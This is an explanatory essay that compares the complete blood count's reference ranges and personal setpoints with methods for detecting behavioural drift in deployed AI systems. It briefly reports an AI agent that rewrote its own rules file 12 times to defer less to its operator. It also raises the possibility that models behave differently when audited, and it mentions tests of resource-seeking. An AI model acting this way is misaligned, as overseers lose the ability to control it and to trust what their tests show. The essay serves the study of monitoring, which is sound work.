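# Is the complete blood count a useful template for detecting drift in AI systems?

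## The blood count, the deployed AI model and the argument for comparing them

A complete blood count (CBC) is a routine laboratory test that counts the cells in a small blood sample and measures haemoglobin and cell size. The laboratory compares each result with a reference interval, the range that contains the central 95% of results from a defined group of healthy people, and software flags results that a person should check. Laboratories run the test billions of times a year, according to American Scientist's *Redefining Normal* (2025).

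Operators of AI systems have no equivalent of the blood count. A chatbot or coding assistant that passed its tests at release may answer differently months later because the provider has changed the model or something around it has changed. Drift is a change over time in how an AI system behaves on comparable inputs, whether or not anyone intended it. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), reviewed how organisations monitor AI systems after release and recorded repeated calls for guidance on methods. The blood count is a natural thing to copy because it is a cheap, standard check for unwanted change in something as complicated as the body. How much of it would carry over depends on details of both the blood count and AI systems, starting with what the test measures.

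### What a blood count measures

Blood carries three kinds of cell. Red cells transport oxygen, white cells defend against infection, and platelets help blood to clot. A complete blood count (CBC) gives the number of each in a set volume of blood. It also gives the concentration of haemoglobin, the protein in red cells that binds oxygen, and the haematocrit, which is the share of the blood's volume that red cells take up. Many laboratories add a differential, a breakdown of the white cells into neutrophils, lymphocytes, monocytes, eosinophils and basophils.

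The remaining figures describe the red cells, and most are calculated from other measurements. Mean cell volume is the average size of a red cell. Multiplying it by the red cell count gives the haematocrit. For example, 5 trillion cells of 90 femtolitres (90 × 10⁻¹⁵ litres) each fill 45% of a litre of blood. Dividing the haemoglobin concentration by the red cell count gives the average amount of haemoglobin per cell, and dividing it by the haematocrit gives the concentration inside the cells. Red cell distribution width measures how much the cells vary in size. A printed CBC can therefore contain a dozen or more numbers based on a smaller set of physical measurements.

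Technicians once counted blood cells by eye under a microscope. In 1953 Wallace Coulter patented a method for counting them by machine. The analyser dilutes the blood in a conductive fluid and draws it through a tiny opening that carries an electric current. Cells conduct poorly, so each one briefly interrupts the current and produces a voltage pulse. The number of pulses gives the cell count, and the height of each pulse gives the cell's volume. Platelets are much smaller than red cells, so the software separates the two with a size threshold. Where sizes overlap, the analyser can count small red cells and debris as platelets, and it may miss large platelets. To measure haemoglobin, the analyser adds a chemical that bursts the red cells, then determines the concentration from how much light the liquid absorbs.

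Volume alone does not separate all the types of white cell, so analysers also shine a laser on the cells as they flow past in single file. The light scattered at a low angle depends mainly on a cell's size, and the light scattered at a high angle depends mainly on how granular its contents are, as *Automated Detection of Dysplasia* explains. Neutrophils are full of granules and lymphocytes are not, so the two types fall in different regions of a plot of these measurements. Some current machines also measure fluorescence. *Analytical agreement and clinical interchangeability of routine complete blood count parameters* compared two machines that both combine fluorescence with electrical impedance but differ in their optics and in the algorithms that turn the signals into counts. The reported neutrophil count is therefore an inference from electrical and optical signals, and machines from different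 makers can infer it differently.

Clinicians order a CBC to help narrow down the cause of symptoms such as fever, abdominal pain or shortness of breath. They also order it for people with no symptoms that point to the blood. Prenatal care includes a CBC, hospitals often repeat it daily for inpatients, and doctors use it to monitor patients on treatments that can suppress blood cells, such as chemotherapy or the psychiatric drug clozapine. The value of a result differs between these uses. In a fairly healthy group, harmless abnormalities may outnumber those caused by disease, and professional bodies in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada advise against a CBC before low-risk surgery for people with no relevant condition. Even a striking result often needs further tests to explain it. For example, low counts of all three kinds of blood cell can mean that the bone marrow is failing,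 but doctors have to examine the marrow to find out why.

### What a deployed AI system consists of

A blood sample comes from one body, whereas an AI system that answers the public is made up of parts, most of which its provider can change separately.

A language model is built around its weights, billions of numbers set during training. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The pick usually involves chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much, so the same question can produce different answers even when nobody has changed the system.

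A deployed AI system includes more than the model's weights. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the possible changes to such a system into three layers. The model layer holds the weights, which change when a provider trains the model further or compresses it to run more cheaply. The system layer includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), the classifiers that screen requests or answers, the retrieval component that fetches documents, the tools the model may use, the amount of computing it may use on an answer, and the software that decides where each request goes. At the surface layer, a company's chatbot may behave differently from the version it sells to programmers, or one model may replace another mid-session. An undisclosed change at any layer counts as a silent update if it affects users.

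Faults outside a model's weights can have large effects. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes a 2025 incident in which three bugs degraded the answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Routing errors affected up to 16% of requests, and another fault inserted stray characters into the output. Programmers using the model through Anthropic's interface saw no change in the interface itself.

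Those programmers would also have struggled to say what had gone wrong. As Chishti and colleagues point out, an outsider who sees different behaviour cannot tell whether the cause is new weights, a revised safety policy, a change in the serving system or ordinary randomness. In their own study, a database function that Sonnet 4 wrote passed all its tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They took this as a sign of a silent infrastructure change, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, by hand, so chance could also explain the result.

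### Changed inputs, changed behaviour and lost capability

"Drift" has an older use in machine learning, where it usually refers to changes in the data. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the view of an expert group convened by the UK medicines regulator. If X is a model's inputs and y is the outcome it should predict, covariate drift is a change in P(X), the mix of cases that arrive. Target drift is a change in P(y), for example when a disease becomes more common. Concept drift is a change in P(y|X), the relation between inputs and outcome, for example when doctors revise the criteria for a diagnosis and answers that were correct become wrong.

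In one of the group's examples, a software update to a mammography scanner subtly altered the images, and the share of women whom the AI system recommended for recall tripled. The AI model had not changed, but an auditor who looked only at the recall rate would have concluded that it was malfunctioning.

Language models have their own versions of this. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) uses "prompt drift" for a shift in how people phrase and use their requests, and "alignment drift" for a shift in safety or cultural standards away from the model. The model itself is unchanged in both cases.

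To isolate a change in the system itself, an auditor has to hold the inputs fixed. *RADE* (2026), a framework for managing language-model systems, offers a simple statistic for doing so:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x}\,[\,g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\,]$$

Here x is a request, and g gives the kind of outcome that a version of the system produces for it: an answer, a refusal, a referral to a human or permission for an action. The statistic D is the probability that two consecutive versions, t and t+1, produce different kinds of outcome for the same request. If an auditor sends 500 fixed requests to both versions and 15 of them lead to different kinds of outcome, D is 0.03. A value above zero is not necessarily a failure, since an update may correct earlier mistakes. D can also be zero when the versions differ, because a right answer and a wrong answer to the same medical question count as the same kind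 of outcome.

Loss of capability is narrower than a change in behaviour. A system has lost a capability when it can no longer do a task under any prompt, whereas a system whose behaviour has changed may only have stopped responding to the old prompt. One success therefore shows that the system has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the auditor used the wrong prompt.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

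In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, an early measurement of drift in a commercial language model, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models then behind ChatGPT. To test programming, they took 50 recent "easy" problems from LeetCode, a site of coding exercises. They asked for code only and submitted each reply directly to the site's automatic judge, which accepted 52% of replies from the March version of GPT-4 and 10% from the June version.

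The score fell because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks, probably so that it would display neatly in a chat window, and the judge could not run the result. When the researchers stripped out everything that was not code, the June version's score rose to 70%, while the March version's stayed at 52%. GPT-4 had therefore become 42 points worse when its replies were run as written, but 18 points better when only the code was run. The fall is the more secure finding. Accepted replies dropped from 26 to 5 out of 50, far more than luck would produce, whereas the rise from 26 to 35 could still be largely due to chance.

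Many readers took the paper as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that it contained no evidence of lost capability. They explained that chatbots acquire their abilities in an expensive first phase of training, which the provider does not repeat for a given model. Fine-tuning, which is cheaper and more frequent, then shapes which abilities show up in response to which prompts. Capability should therefore stay fairly constant while behaviour changes, and they thought the paper had found this pattern.

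Narayanan and Kapoor also criticized the paper's mathematics test, which asked whether a given number was prime, because every number in the version they examined was prime. When they added 500 composite numbers, they found that both versions of GPT-4 were mostly guessing. The March version nearly always answered "prime", and the June version nearly always answered "composite". A revision of the paper from October 2023 uses 500 numbers of each kind and still reports a fall in accuracy, from 84.0% to 51.1%. But Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30. Many of the composites in the revision will therefore have had an obvious factor such as 2 or 5, and these easy cases may account for part of the March version's better score.

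Another part comes from a change in how the model followed instructions. Asking the March version to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. When given the same request, the June version did not follow it, its replies averaged about four characters, and its accuracy did not improve.

Narayanan and Kapoor thought the change could still cause harm. People build working habits and software around the way a model responds, and both can break when the responses change, even if a new prompt would bring the old ability back. James Zou, who co-wrote the paper, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to tell in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

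The dispute does not change the finding that the models drifted. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed. Two runs of the same version differed on only 2.8% of answers for March and 7.0% for June, so randomness cannot explain most of the change. Much of the change can also be missed if only a single score is tracked. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, some from wrong to right and others from right to wrong.

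OpenAI offered the March and June models side by side as snapshots, which are fixed versions with separate dates. The fall from 52% to 10% therefore shows how far two successive versions can differ, and is not evidence that a provider changed a model under an unchanged name. Chishti and colleagues share a common misreading of the study when they cite the fall as drift "without any version change".

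### Jeong's case for a medicine of models

Asking two versions of a model the same fixed set of questions and comparing their answers already resembles a laboratory test. Jihoon Jeong, a physician and researcher in South Korea, goes much further in *Model Medicine* (2026), proposing to organise the whole study of AI faults along medical lines, with an anatomy, a physiology, a classification of disorders, diagnostic procedures and treatments.

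Jeong points out that a doctor cannot look at a patient's liver or watch immune cells attack an infection, so she works in layers. She observes outward signs, asks about symptoms, orders tests that make internal states visible, compares the findings with known conditions, treats the patient and follows up. Jeong thinks medicine developed this procedure to deal with complex systems whose internal states nobody can observe directly, and that living tissue just happened to be the first such system. An engineer whose model produces false statements is in the same position, since she cannot see why it does so. Medicine has spent centuries on the problem, so Jeong thinks inventing a rival scheme from nothing would be wasteful. He adds that researchers who study model internals, harmful outputs, benchmarks and live monitoring seldom share a vocabulary, and that a medical framework would help them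 see how their work connects.

One of Jeong's examples shows why he wants several layers. An AI agent on a platform called OpenClaw had permission to edit the file that described its personality and rules. The file changed 14 times in 30 days. The agent made 12 of those changes itself, and they tended to make it defer less to its operator. Its weights stayed the same, so a scan of them would not have detected the changes. Jeong therefore separates a model's "core", its weights, from the "shells" around it: the hardware, the instructions, and an environment that includes memory files and past conversation.

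One objection to the comparison is that it is anthropomorphic. A model cannot fall ill, and speaking of its symptoms may import assumptions that are true only of organisms. Jeong raises this objection and answers that he relies on "structural isomorphism", meaning that a person examining a model faces the same kind of problem as a person examining a patient. He does not claim that models are alive, conscious or biological.

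That reply is sound, but "isomorphism" overstates what Jeong shows. In mathematics the word means an exact, part-by-part correspondence, whereas his argument establishes only that two investigators share a predicament, and they can still need different instruments. His vocabulary also goes beyond the claim he defends. He labels one model "The Neurotic Poet" and describes another system as having what appeared to be genuine cognitive experiences, though his core argument needs neither description.

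Jeong acknowledges that much of the programme is still a plan. Of his five diagnostic layers, the scan of model internals works, the behavioural profile lacks validation beyond a few initial cases, and the other three exist only as concepts. He also does not recommend a blood count specifically. He likens current AI benchmarks to a medicine made up entirely of blood tests, whose results would be "precise, reproducible, and radically incomplete". On his account, a routine panel for AI systems could be one layer of an examination. The general case for Model Medicine does not establish whether the blood count is a good template for that layer.

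### The argument for the template

The argument for using the blood count as a template for detecting drift in AI systems depends on five specific premises, each of which could be true or false independently of the others.

1. A small, repeatable panel can summarise the system's behaviour. A CBC reduces billions of cells to a page of numbers, and another laboratory can produce the same page from the same blood. The AI counterpart is a fixed set of questions that an auditor asks in the same way each time. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, built one from three groups of questions, which cover self-interested behaviour, acceptance of human oversight, and refusal of harmful requests.

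2. Each measure has a normal against which to read it. A haemoglobin value means little until the doctor knows what healthy people have, or what this patient had last year. For an AI system the comparison could be with other models or with the same system's earlier results.

3. An abnormal reading makes trouble likely enough to justify a closer look. The premise does not require the reading to identify the fault. It does require that faults are common enough among the systems under test, and false alarms rare enough, for a follow-up to be worth its cost.

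4. Cheap automatic sorting can direct scarce expert review. In haematology, software passes most results and sends roughly 10–25% of samples to a person, who examines a stained smear of the blood under a microscope. An AI monitor on this pattern would score every answer by machine and pass a small share to human specialists.

5. The system does not alter itself in response to the test. The number of red cells in a tube stays the same whether or not an analyser is about to count them. The corresponding assumption for an AI model is that it treats an auditor's questions as it would treat the same questions from an ordinary user.

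## How normal ranges are set for populations and for individuals

A haemoglobin of 137 g/L is normal for a man. If the same man had 150 g/L a year ago, the drop is probably too large to be explained by chance, and his doctor may want to find the cause. His result is normal for the population but probably not for him, and laboratories set population and individual ranges in quite different ways.

### Building a reference interval

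Timbrell (2024), in *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry*, describes how before the 1960s each laboratory made its own "normal range" from a loosely defined group of people. Patients who moved between regions could get results that were not comparable. At a congress in 1969, Ralph Gräsbeck and Nils-Erik Saris proposed that laboratories instead choose proper control subjects, as in an experiment, and use the middle 95% of their results as the range. They also wanted to replace the word "normal", which can mean healthy, common or bell-shaped.

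Expert panels turned the proposal into formal guidance. The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), a US standards body, publishes the guideline in use today, known as EP28. A working group under Horowitz wrote the current edition, *Defining, Establishing, and Verifying Reference Intervals in the Clinical Laboratory* (2010), and CLSI reaffirmed it without changes in 2020.

*Establishment of reference intervals for hematological parameters of adult population* (Borai, Ichihara and colleagues, 2023) followed a closely related international protocol in western Saudi Arabia. The team recruited 409 apparently healthy adults aged 18 to 65. Each volunteer answered a questionnaire about illnesses, medicines and habits, and the team excluded six people with conditions such as sickle cell anaemia and leukaemia. The rest avoided hard exercise for three days, fasted for at least ten hours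 and sat still for half an hour before giving blood between 7 and 10 in the morning. These rules remove differences caused by the timing and conditions of sampling, such as posture, which can alter a blood count on its own.

The simplest way to calculate an interval from the results is to sort them and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. With 120 people, the lower limit is roughly the third-lowest result and the upper limit the third-highest. A single extreme value can move a limit, so laboratories look for outliers first. One old rule is to discard the most extreme result if the gap between it and the next result is more than a third of the whole range.

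EP28 recommends at least 120 people so that the laboratory can also estimate how uncertain each limit is. A healthy person's result has a 0.975 chance of lying above the true 2.5th percentile, so the chance that all 120 results do is 0.975¹²⁰, or about 5%. A 90% confidence interval allows a 5% error at each end, so the lowest of the 120 results can serve as the bottom of the interval for the lower limit. With 100 people, the chance is 8%, which is too high for even the lowest result to be used this way.

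Borai and colleagues used the main alternative, which is to transform the results to fit a bell curve, calculate the limits from the mean and standard deviation, and convert those limits back to the original scale. Extreme values affect this method less. Ozarda (2016), in *Reference intervals*, reports that the two methods gave very similar limits in a large international study.

A laboratory also has to decide whether to use one interval for everyone. Borai and colleagues divided the spread between groups by the spread between individuals, and set separate intervals when the ratio reached 0.4. For haemoglobin, the ratio was 1.4 between the sexes and 0.2 between age groups, so they set separate intervals for men (136–180 g/L) and women (110–152 g/L) but not for different age groups. Where people live can also matter. Kenyan adults in a parallel study had a high upper limit for haemoglobin,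 which Borai and colleagues attribute to Nairobi's altitude, since the body makes more red cells when less oxygen is available.

Each group needs its own 120 people, so every split adds to the work. The international protocol now sets a minimum of 500 people per country. Most laboratories cannot afford this, so they adopt an interval from a manufacturer or a published study, which EP28 allows them to check on as few as 20 local people. Others estimate intervals from the patient results already in their computers, using statistical methods to try to identify the healthy majority. This is far cheaper, but the laboratory knows little about the people tested and has to rely on the methods to exclude those who are ill.

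The 95% figure is a convention. Timbrell found no theory showing that it is the best choice, and cites researchers who prefer 99.9% because it would label far fewer healthy people abnormal. A 99.9% interval would also miss more disease. Under the usual 95% rule, one healthy person in 20 falls outside the interval for any given measurement, even when the laboratory makes no mistakes.

### Healthy people with low neutrophil counts

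For some groups the error rate is much higher than one in 20. People with the Duffy-null blood type have a genetic variant that leaves their red cells without a protein called the Duffy antigen. The variant is common where people have long lived with *Plasmodium vivax* malaria, because the parasite uses that protein to enter red cells. It also appears to make neutrophils, the white cells that defend against bacteria, move more readily from the blood into the tissues. Tsiamita, Aiken and colleagues (2025), in *Medical haematology trial eligibility and the Duffy null‐associated neutrophil count*, report that people with this blood type have 30–40% fewer neutrophils in their blood than other people, with no added risk of infection.

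Barouqa, Ashfaq and colleagues (2026), in *Establishing Reference Intervals for White Blood Cell and Absolute Neutrophil Counts*, searched six years of records at a hospital in Alabama and found 122 healthy Duffy-null adults. The central 95% of their neutrophil counts ran from 1.01 to 4.34 billion per litre, with a median of 1.45. The hospital's reference interval was 1.80 to 7.30, so more than half of these healthy people would have counted as low.

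That share is probably too high for Duffy-null people in general. The 122 had come to hospital and had their blood typed there, and in another US group, cited by Tsiamita and colleagues, only 10% of Duffy-null people had a count below 1.5. But the problem appears in several countries. Barouqa and colleagues cite a study by Hibbs and colleagues in which 21.7% of healthy Duffy-null participants fell below the local interval in the United States, 26.0% in the United Kingdom, 27.9% in Namibia and 50.9% in Saudi Arabia. *The Duffy-null phenotype in Saudi Arabia* gives the lower limit there as 2.5 billion per litre, which is unusually high and helps to explain the Saudi figure.

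The label can harm patients. *Frequency of benign neutropenia among Black versus White individuals* reports that doctors took bone marrow samples from Black patients with mildly low counts more often than from White patients. The procedure is painful and cost about $6,000 at the hospital concerned. *Systematic Duffy phenotyping reveals high prevalence of Duffy-null genotype among neutropenic patients* (Saiz Sierra, Ferrando Núñez and colleagues, 2026) also lists delayed treatment and exclusion from clinical trials as harms.

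A separate interval is the obvious remedy, but laboratories would need to define it by Duffy blood type, because ethnicity is a poor substitute. In a large British data set, *The Duffy-null genotype and risk of infection* found a mean count of 2.82 billion per litre in Black participants with the Duffy-null genotype and 4.43 in Black participants without it. Among participants of other ethnicities, those with the genotype had counts lower by about the same amount. An interval for Black patients would therefore mix two groups with different normal counts and leave out Duffy-null people of other ethnicities.

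The Alabama study also shows how imprecise an interval from about 120 people can be. The 90% confidence interval for its upper limit runs from 2.85 to 5.23, about 70% of the reference interval's width. Coskun (2024), in *Diagnosis Based on Population Data versus Personalized Data*, says laboratories should accept at most 20%. The lower limit, which matters more here, is much more precise, with a confidence interval of 0.81 to 1.11.

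### Iron deficiency in the reference sample

A reference interval can also be wrong in the opposite direction and classify ill people as healthy. Iron deficiency lowers haemoglobin, often without symptoms that volunteers would report on a questionnaire. If many volunteers have it, their low results pull the lower limit down, and the laboratory classifies other people with the same deficiency as normal.

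Borai and colleagues looked for this in their Saudi volunteers. After calculating a first set of intervals, they removed anyone with an abnormal result on related tests, such as iron, ferritin (a protein that stores iron) and red cell size. They then recalculated the intervals and repeated the procedure, six times in all. The men's lower limit for haemoglobin rose from 130 to 136 g/L. The women's rose from 97 to 110 g/L, so a woman with 100 g/L would have counted as normal under the first calculation but anaemic under the last.

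Hidden anaemia explains the change in the haemoglobin limits better than simple trimming of the range does. The procedure left 144 of the 206 men and 140 of the 197 women in the calculation, and some of those it removed were surely healthy, since every test marks a few healthy people as abnormal. But simple trimming would have pulled in both ends of the range. The upper limits barely moved (from 151 to 152 g/L in women and from 178 to 180 g/L in men), and the lower limit moved most in women, who lose iron through menstruation.

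Even the corrected sample probably still included people with iron deficiency. The women's final ferritin interval started at 4.5 ng/mL, but the World Health Organization treats a value below 15 ng/mL as a sign of iron deficiency in healthy adults. The procedure compares each person with limits calculated from the same group. When a deficiency is common enough, the initial limits are too low and repeating the procedure will not fully correct them, so the laboratory needs a standard from outside the group.

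### Decision limits and critical values

In both the Duffy-null and the iron-deficiency cases, the interval correctly reflected how common a result was in some group, but not whether the result was harmful. To judge harm, doctors use decision limits, which researchers set by studying what happens to people above and below a threshold.

Coskun notes that the American Diabetes Association diagnoses diabetes from a fasting glucose of 126 mg/dL, which is higher than the upper limit of the reference interval. A person can therefore fall outside the interval without having the disease. To choose a decision limit such as this one, researchers study people with and without the disease and work out, for each possible threshold, how many of the sick it would catch and how many of the healthy it would wrongly include. A reference interval requires data only from healthy people, so researchers can set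 the share of healthy people who fall inside it without knowing how many sick people will too.

Ozarda uses HDL cholesterol in Turkey to show how a reference interval can conflict with a decision limit. The decision limit is 1.036 mmol/L, and HDL below that level is associated with a higher risk of heart disease. Turkish adults have unusually low HDL, and Turkey has a high rate of heart disease. A reference interval based on healthy Turkish volunteers would therefore include many values below the decision limit. Ozarda wants laboratories to print the two separately, because some reports list a decision limit in the column for reference intervals.

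A critical value is a result so extreme that the laboratory contacts the doctor immediately. Hospitals choose their own critical values. A common one is a platelet count below 20 billion per litre, because a patient with so few platelets may bleed seriously without an injury. A man's haemoglobin of 130 g/L is outside the Saudi reference interval, but it is not extreme enough to need an urgent call.

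Decision limits are more useful than reference intervals when they exist, but they are expensive to establish because studies must follow many people for long enough to see who comes to harm. Most results on a blood count are still printed beside a reference interval.

### How much one person's blood count varies

A healthy person's results do not wander across the whole population range. They fluctuate around a personal level, the setpoint, and different people have different setpoints. Laboratory scientists express both kinds of variation as a coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The index of individuality compares them:

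$$\text{Index of individuality} = \frac{CV_i}{CV_g}$$

CVi is the variation within one person, and CVg is the variation between people's setpoints. Ozarda recounts that in 1974 the statistician Eugene Harris showed how the ratio CVi/CVg affects the usefulness of population ranges. When the ratio is above 1.4, one person's results cover much of the population range, so the range is a fair guide to that person. When it is below 0.6, they cover only a small part of the range, and a large change in that person can go unnoticed.

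Suppose that the index is 0.5 and that a woman's setpoint lies in the middle of the population range. The standard deviation between people is then twice that of her own fluctuations, so the population's total standard deviation is √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24 times hers. To leave the population range, she has to move 1.96 × 2.24, or about 4.4, of her own standard deviations, although a move of two would already be unusual for her. By contrast, a healthy person whose setpoint lies close to a limit will cross it repeatedly.

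The best evidence on how blood counts behave over the long term comes from *Hematologic setpoints are a stable and patient-specific deep phenotype* (Foy, Petherbridge and colleagues, 2023), which used outpatient blood counts from 2002 to 2021 at a large Boston hospital group. *Nature* published the study in 2025. The researchers included adults who had at least five counts, each more than 30 days from any other blood test, and no hospital stay longer than 48 hours. For each measure, they fitted up to three overlapping bell curves to a patient's results and took the centre of the largest one as the setpoint. A few unusual results from an infection would fall under a smaller curve and not affect the setpoint.

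Over 20 years, the variation within a patient was only 30–70% of the variation between patients, and close to the within-patient variation other researchers had measured over a few weeks. For most measures, the index of individuality was well below 0.6. Foy's own article in American Scientist describes the published work, which covered more than 50,000 patients and found personal ranges about three times narrower than the population's. For example, the usual range for white cells is 4 to 11 billion per litre, but one healthy person might stay between 4.5 and 7 and another between 7.5 and 10.

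Foy and colleagues then combined nine of the measures. They drew an interval around each of a patient's nine setpoints and counted how many other patients fitted inside all nine. For the average patient only 2% did, so the set distinguishes a typical adult from 98% of others. It doesn't identify an individual, because 2% of 50,000 people is still 1,000 people.

The setpoints shifted after menopause, pregnancy, removal of the spleen and the onset of thyroid or liver disease. Ageing changed most of them by less than 1% per decade. Close relatives had similar setpoints while couples did not, which suggests that genes account for much of the difference between people.

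Setpoints also predicted later illness, even when they were within the normal range. Foy reports that patients with a high white cell setpoint were more likely to develop type 2 diabetes, and nearly twice as likely to die of any cause as similar patients with a low one. A departure from the setpoint could matter as much as the setpoint. In the preprint, patients who usually had a high white cell count but now had a low one were the most likely to die within a year (6.9%). Some of these patients might have looked normal to a doctor who checked only the population range.

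These associations do not show that lowering a person's white cell count would protect them. The study also included only patients who survived each collection period and stayed out of hospital, which favours people whose blood counts were stable. However, the setpoints remained visible even though the hospitals replaced their analysers several times in those 20 years.

Fitzgerald, Grote Beverborg and colleagues (2019), in *Population data provide evidence against the presence of a set point*, argue that the body does not regulate haemoglobin around a setpoint. Their objection concerns the mechanism, whereas a personal range requires only that a healthy person's results stay near the same level for whatever reason. The Boston data support that stability.

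### How large a difference has to be

Two results from one person will almost never be identical. The reference change value (RCV) is the smallest difference between them that chance is unlikely to explain:

$$RCV = 1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{CV_a^2 + CV_i^2}$$

CVa is the analytical variation, or how much the machine's readings differ when it measures the same sample repeatedly. CVi is again the variation within the person. The two are independent, so their squares add. The √2 accounts for fluctuation in both results, and the 1.96 is there because 95% of chance differences fall within 1.96 standard deviations.

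If haemoglobin has a CVa of 1% and a CVi of 2.7%, the last square root is √(1 + 7.29) ≈ 2.88%, and the RCV is 1.96 × 1.414 × 2.88, or about 8%. The man whose haemoglobin fell from 150 to 137 g/L lost 8.7%, so the change is probably real, although both values lie inside the Saudi interval for men. It may still be harmless, for example if he had donated blood.

Whether the fall counts depends heavily on CVi. With a CVi of 3% instead of 2.7%, the RCV would be 8.8% and the same fall would no longer count. Laboratories usually take CVi from studies of healthy volunteers, and the European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine keeps a database of such estimates. Because these estimates are averages over many people, a man whose haemoglobin fluctuates more than most will get false alarms, while a large fall may go unnoticed in a man whose level is usually very steady.

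Even when the inputs are right, chance will make about one pair of results in 20 differ by more than the RCV among people in whom nothing has changed. The formula also does not account for regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high or low result to be followed by a more ordinary one. If a doctor repeats a test because the first result looked odd, part of the difference between the two results will come from this effect.

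### Personal ranges that start from the population

An RCV uses only two results. Many patients have more, and a range based on all of them should be better, but a new patient has no history to use. Røys, Viste and colleagues (2025) solve this in *A Parametric Empirical Bayes Approach to Personalized Reference Intervals* by starting from the population's values and moving towards the individual's as results come in.

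Their method is Bayesian in spirit: it combines what the laboratory knows about people in general with what it has measured in this person. The estimate of a person's setpoint is

$$\hat{Y} = \mu + B_n(\bar{X}_n - \mu), \qquad B_n = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_i^2/n}$$

where μ is the population mean, X̄ₙ is the average of the person's n earlier results, σg is the standard deviation between people and σi the standard deviation within one person. The weight Bₙ lies between 0 and 1. With no earlier results it is 0, and the estimate is the population mean. As n grows it approaches 1, and the estimate approaches the person's own average. The next result should then fall, 95% of the time, within

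$$\hat{Y} \pm 1.96 \times \sigma_{pop}\sqrt{1 - B_1 B_n}$$

where σpop is the standard deviation of the whole population. With no results, this is the ordinary reference interval.

A population mean of 158 g/L and a standard deviation of 11.2 g/L reproduce the Saudi men's interval. If the same man's results average 150 g/L, his own standard deviation, including variation from the machine, is 2.88% of that, or 4.3 g/L. His personal range then develops as follows.

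| Earlier results | Estimated setpoint (g/L) | Range for the next result (g/L) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 158 | 136–180 |
| 1 | 151 | 140–163 |
| 5 | 150 | 141–160 |
| Very many | 150 | 142–158 |

A single earlier result narrows the range by almost half, and all additional results together narrow it much less. With one earlier result, a reading of 137 g/L would fall outside the range. One result helps this much because levels vary far more between men than within one man over time. Røys and colleagues found B₁ to be 0.92 for creatinine, a measure of kidney function, which means that one result narrows the range by about 60%. For the hormone cortisol, B₁ was 0.43, which means a narrowing of only 10%.

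They tested the method on nine blood chemicals and hormones, using weekly samples from 30 healthy volunteers over ten weeks. About 5% of healthy results should fall outside a well-made 95% range. For phosphate, 5.4% fell outside the population range and 3.7% outside the personal range, even though the personal range was narrower. For albumin, a blood protein, the figures were 4.7% and 0.3%, so the personal range was probably still wider than it needed to be. The test shows that narrower ranges need not cause more false alarms, but because all the volunteers were healthy, it does not show that they catch disease sooner. None of the nine measures was part of a blood count. However, Foy and colleagues found that for eight of the nine measures they studied, a result outside a patient's own range predicted death better than one outside the population range.

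If a laboratory takes σi from the population, it can set a useful personal range from one earlier result. If it also estimates the person's own variation, it typically needs at least five. Even with five, the calculated standard deviation is so uncertain that the true one could be 0.6 to 2.9 times as large. A laboratory with only a short history for a person therefore does better to use the population value, which requires measurements from other people.

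Personal ranges also rest on the assumption that the person was well when the earlier samples were taken. A woman who has been short of iron for ten years will have a steady, low haemoglobin, which will fall within a range built from her history. Detecting the problem requires comparing her results with those of healthy people. Anti-doping authorities make the same assumption when they use personal ranges for athletes.

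Slow change is even harder to detect. Suppose a man's haemoglobin starts at 150 g/L and falls by 3 g/L every year. A doctor who compares each result only with the one before will never see a difference close to the RCV. The method of Røys and colleagues does better, but each new result lowers the estimated setpoint. Ignoring random fluctuation, the man first falls below his personal range at the sixth yearly test, at 135 g/L. By then he is also below the ordinary interval for men, so the personal range has found the change no sooner than the ordinary interval would have. Comparing each result with his first would have found it a year earlier.

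## Whether AI models have a population to compare with

When a patient's own history is misleading, a doctor can compare the patient with other people, because a laboratory can easily find a few hundred to test. To make the same comparison for an AI system, an auditor has to decide what counts as the equivalent of one patient and then find enough of them.

### What counts as one patient

What counts as normal for an AI system depends on what we treat as the patient. It could be a model family such as OpenAI's GPT or Alibaba's Qwen, one snapshot from that family, a deployment (a snapshot with its instructions, filters and tools), or a single conversation.

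A reference range for a model family would have to be wide enough to cover all its versions, and successive versions can differ as much as the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 did. An update that made behaviour worse could easily fall inside that range.

A snapshot's weights never change, so repeated tests under the same conditions should differ only by chance. A range for a snapshot therefore describes noise, and a result outside it suggests that something other than the weights has changed. Results depend on the test conditions. Kaplan tests what he calls an "arm", which consists of the weights, the sampling settings and whether the model reasons before it answers. One of his question sets checks whether a model turns down resources and influence that its task does not require. A small Qwen model did so about 96% of the time with reasoning on and about 85% with it off.

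Deployments of the same model can differ even more. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, compared four chatbots on their consumer websites and through their programming interfaces (APIs). In one test they gave each chatbot both sides of the same quarrel, in separate conversations, and counted how often it told both parties that they were not at fault. DeepSeek did this for 43% of quarrels on its website and 82.3% through its API. Filters can also change a model's safety grade. In MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, two Mistral models earn a grade of "Fair" on their own and "Good" when a filter checks their output.

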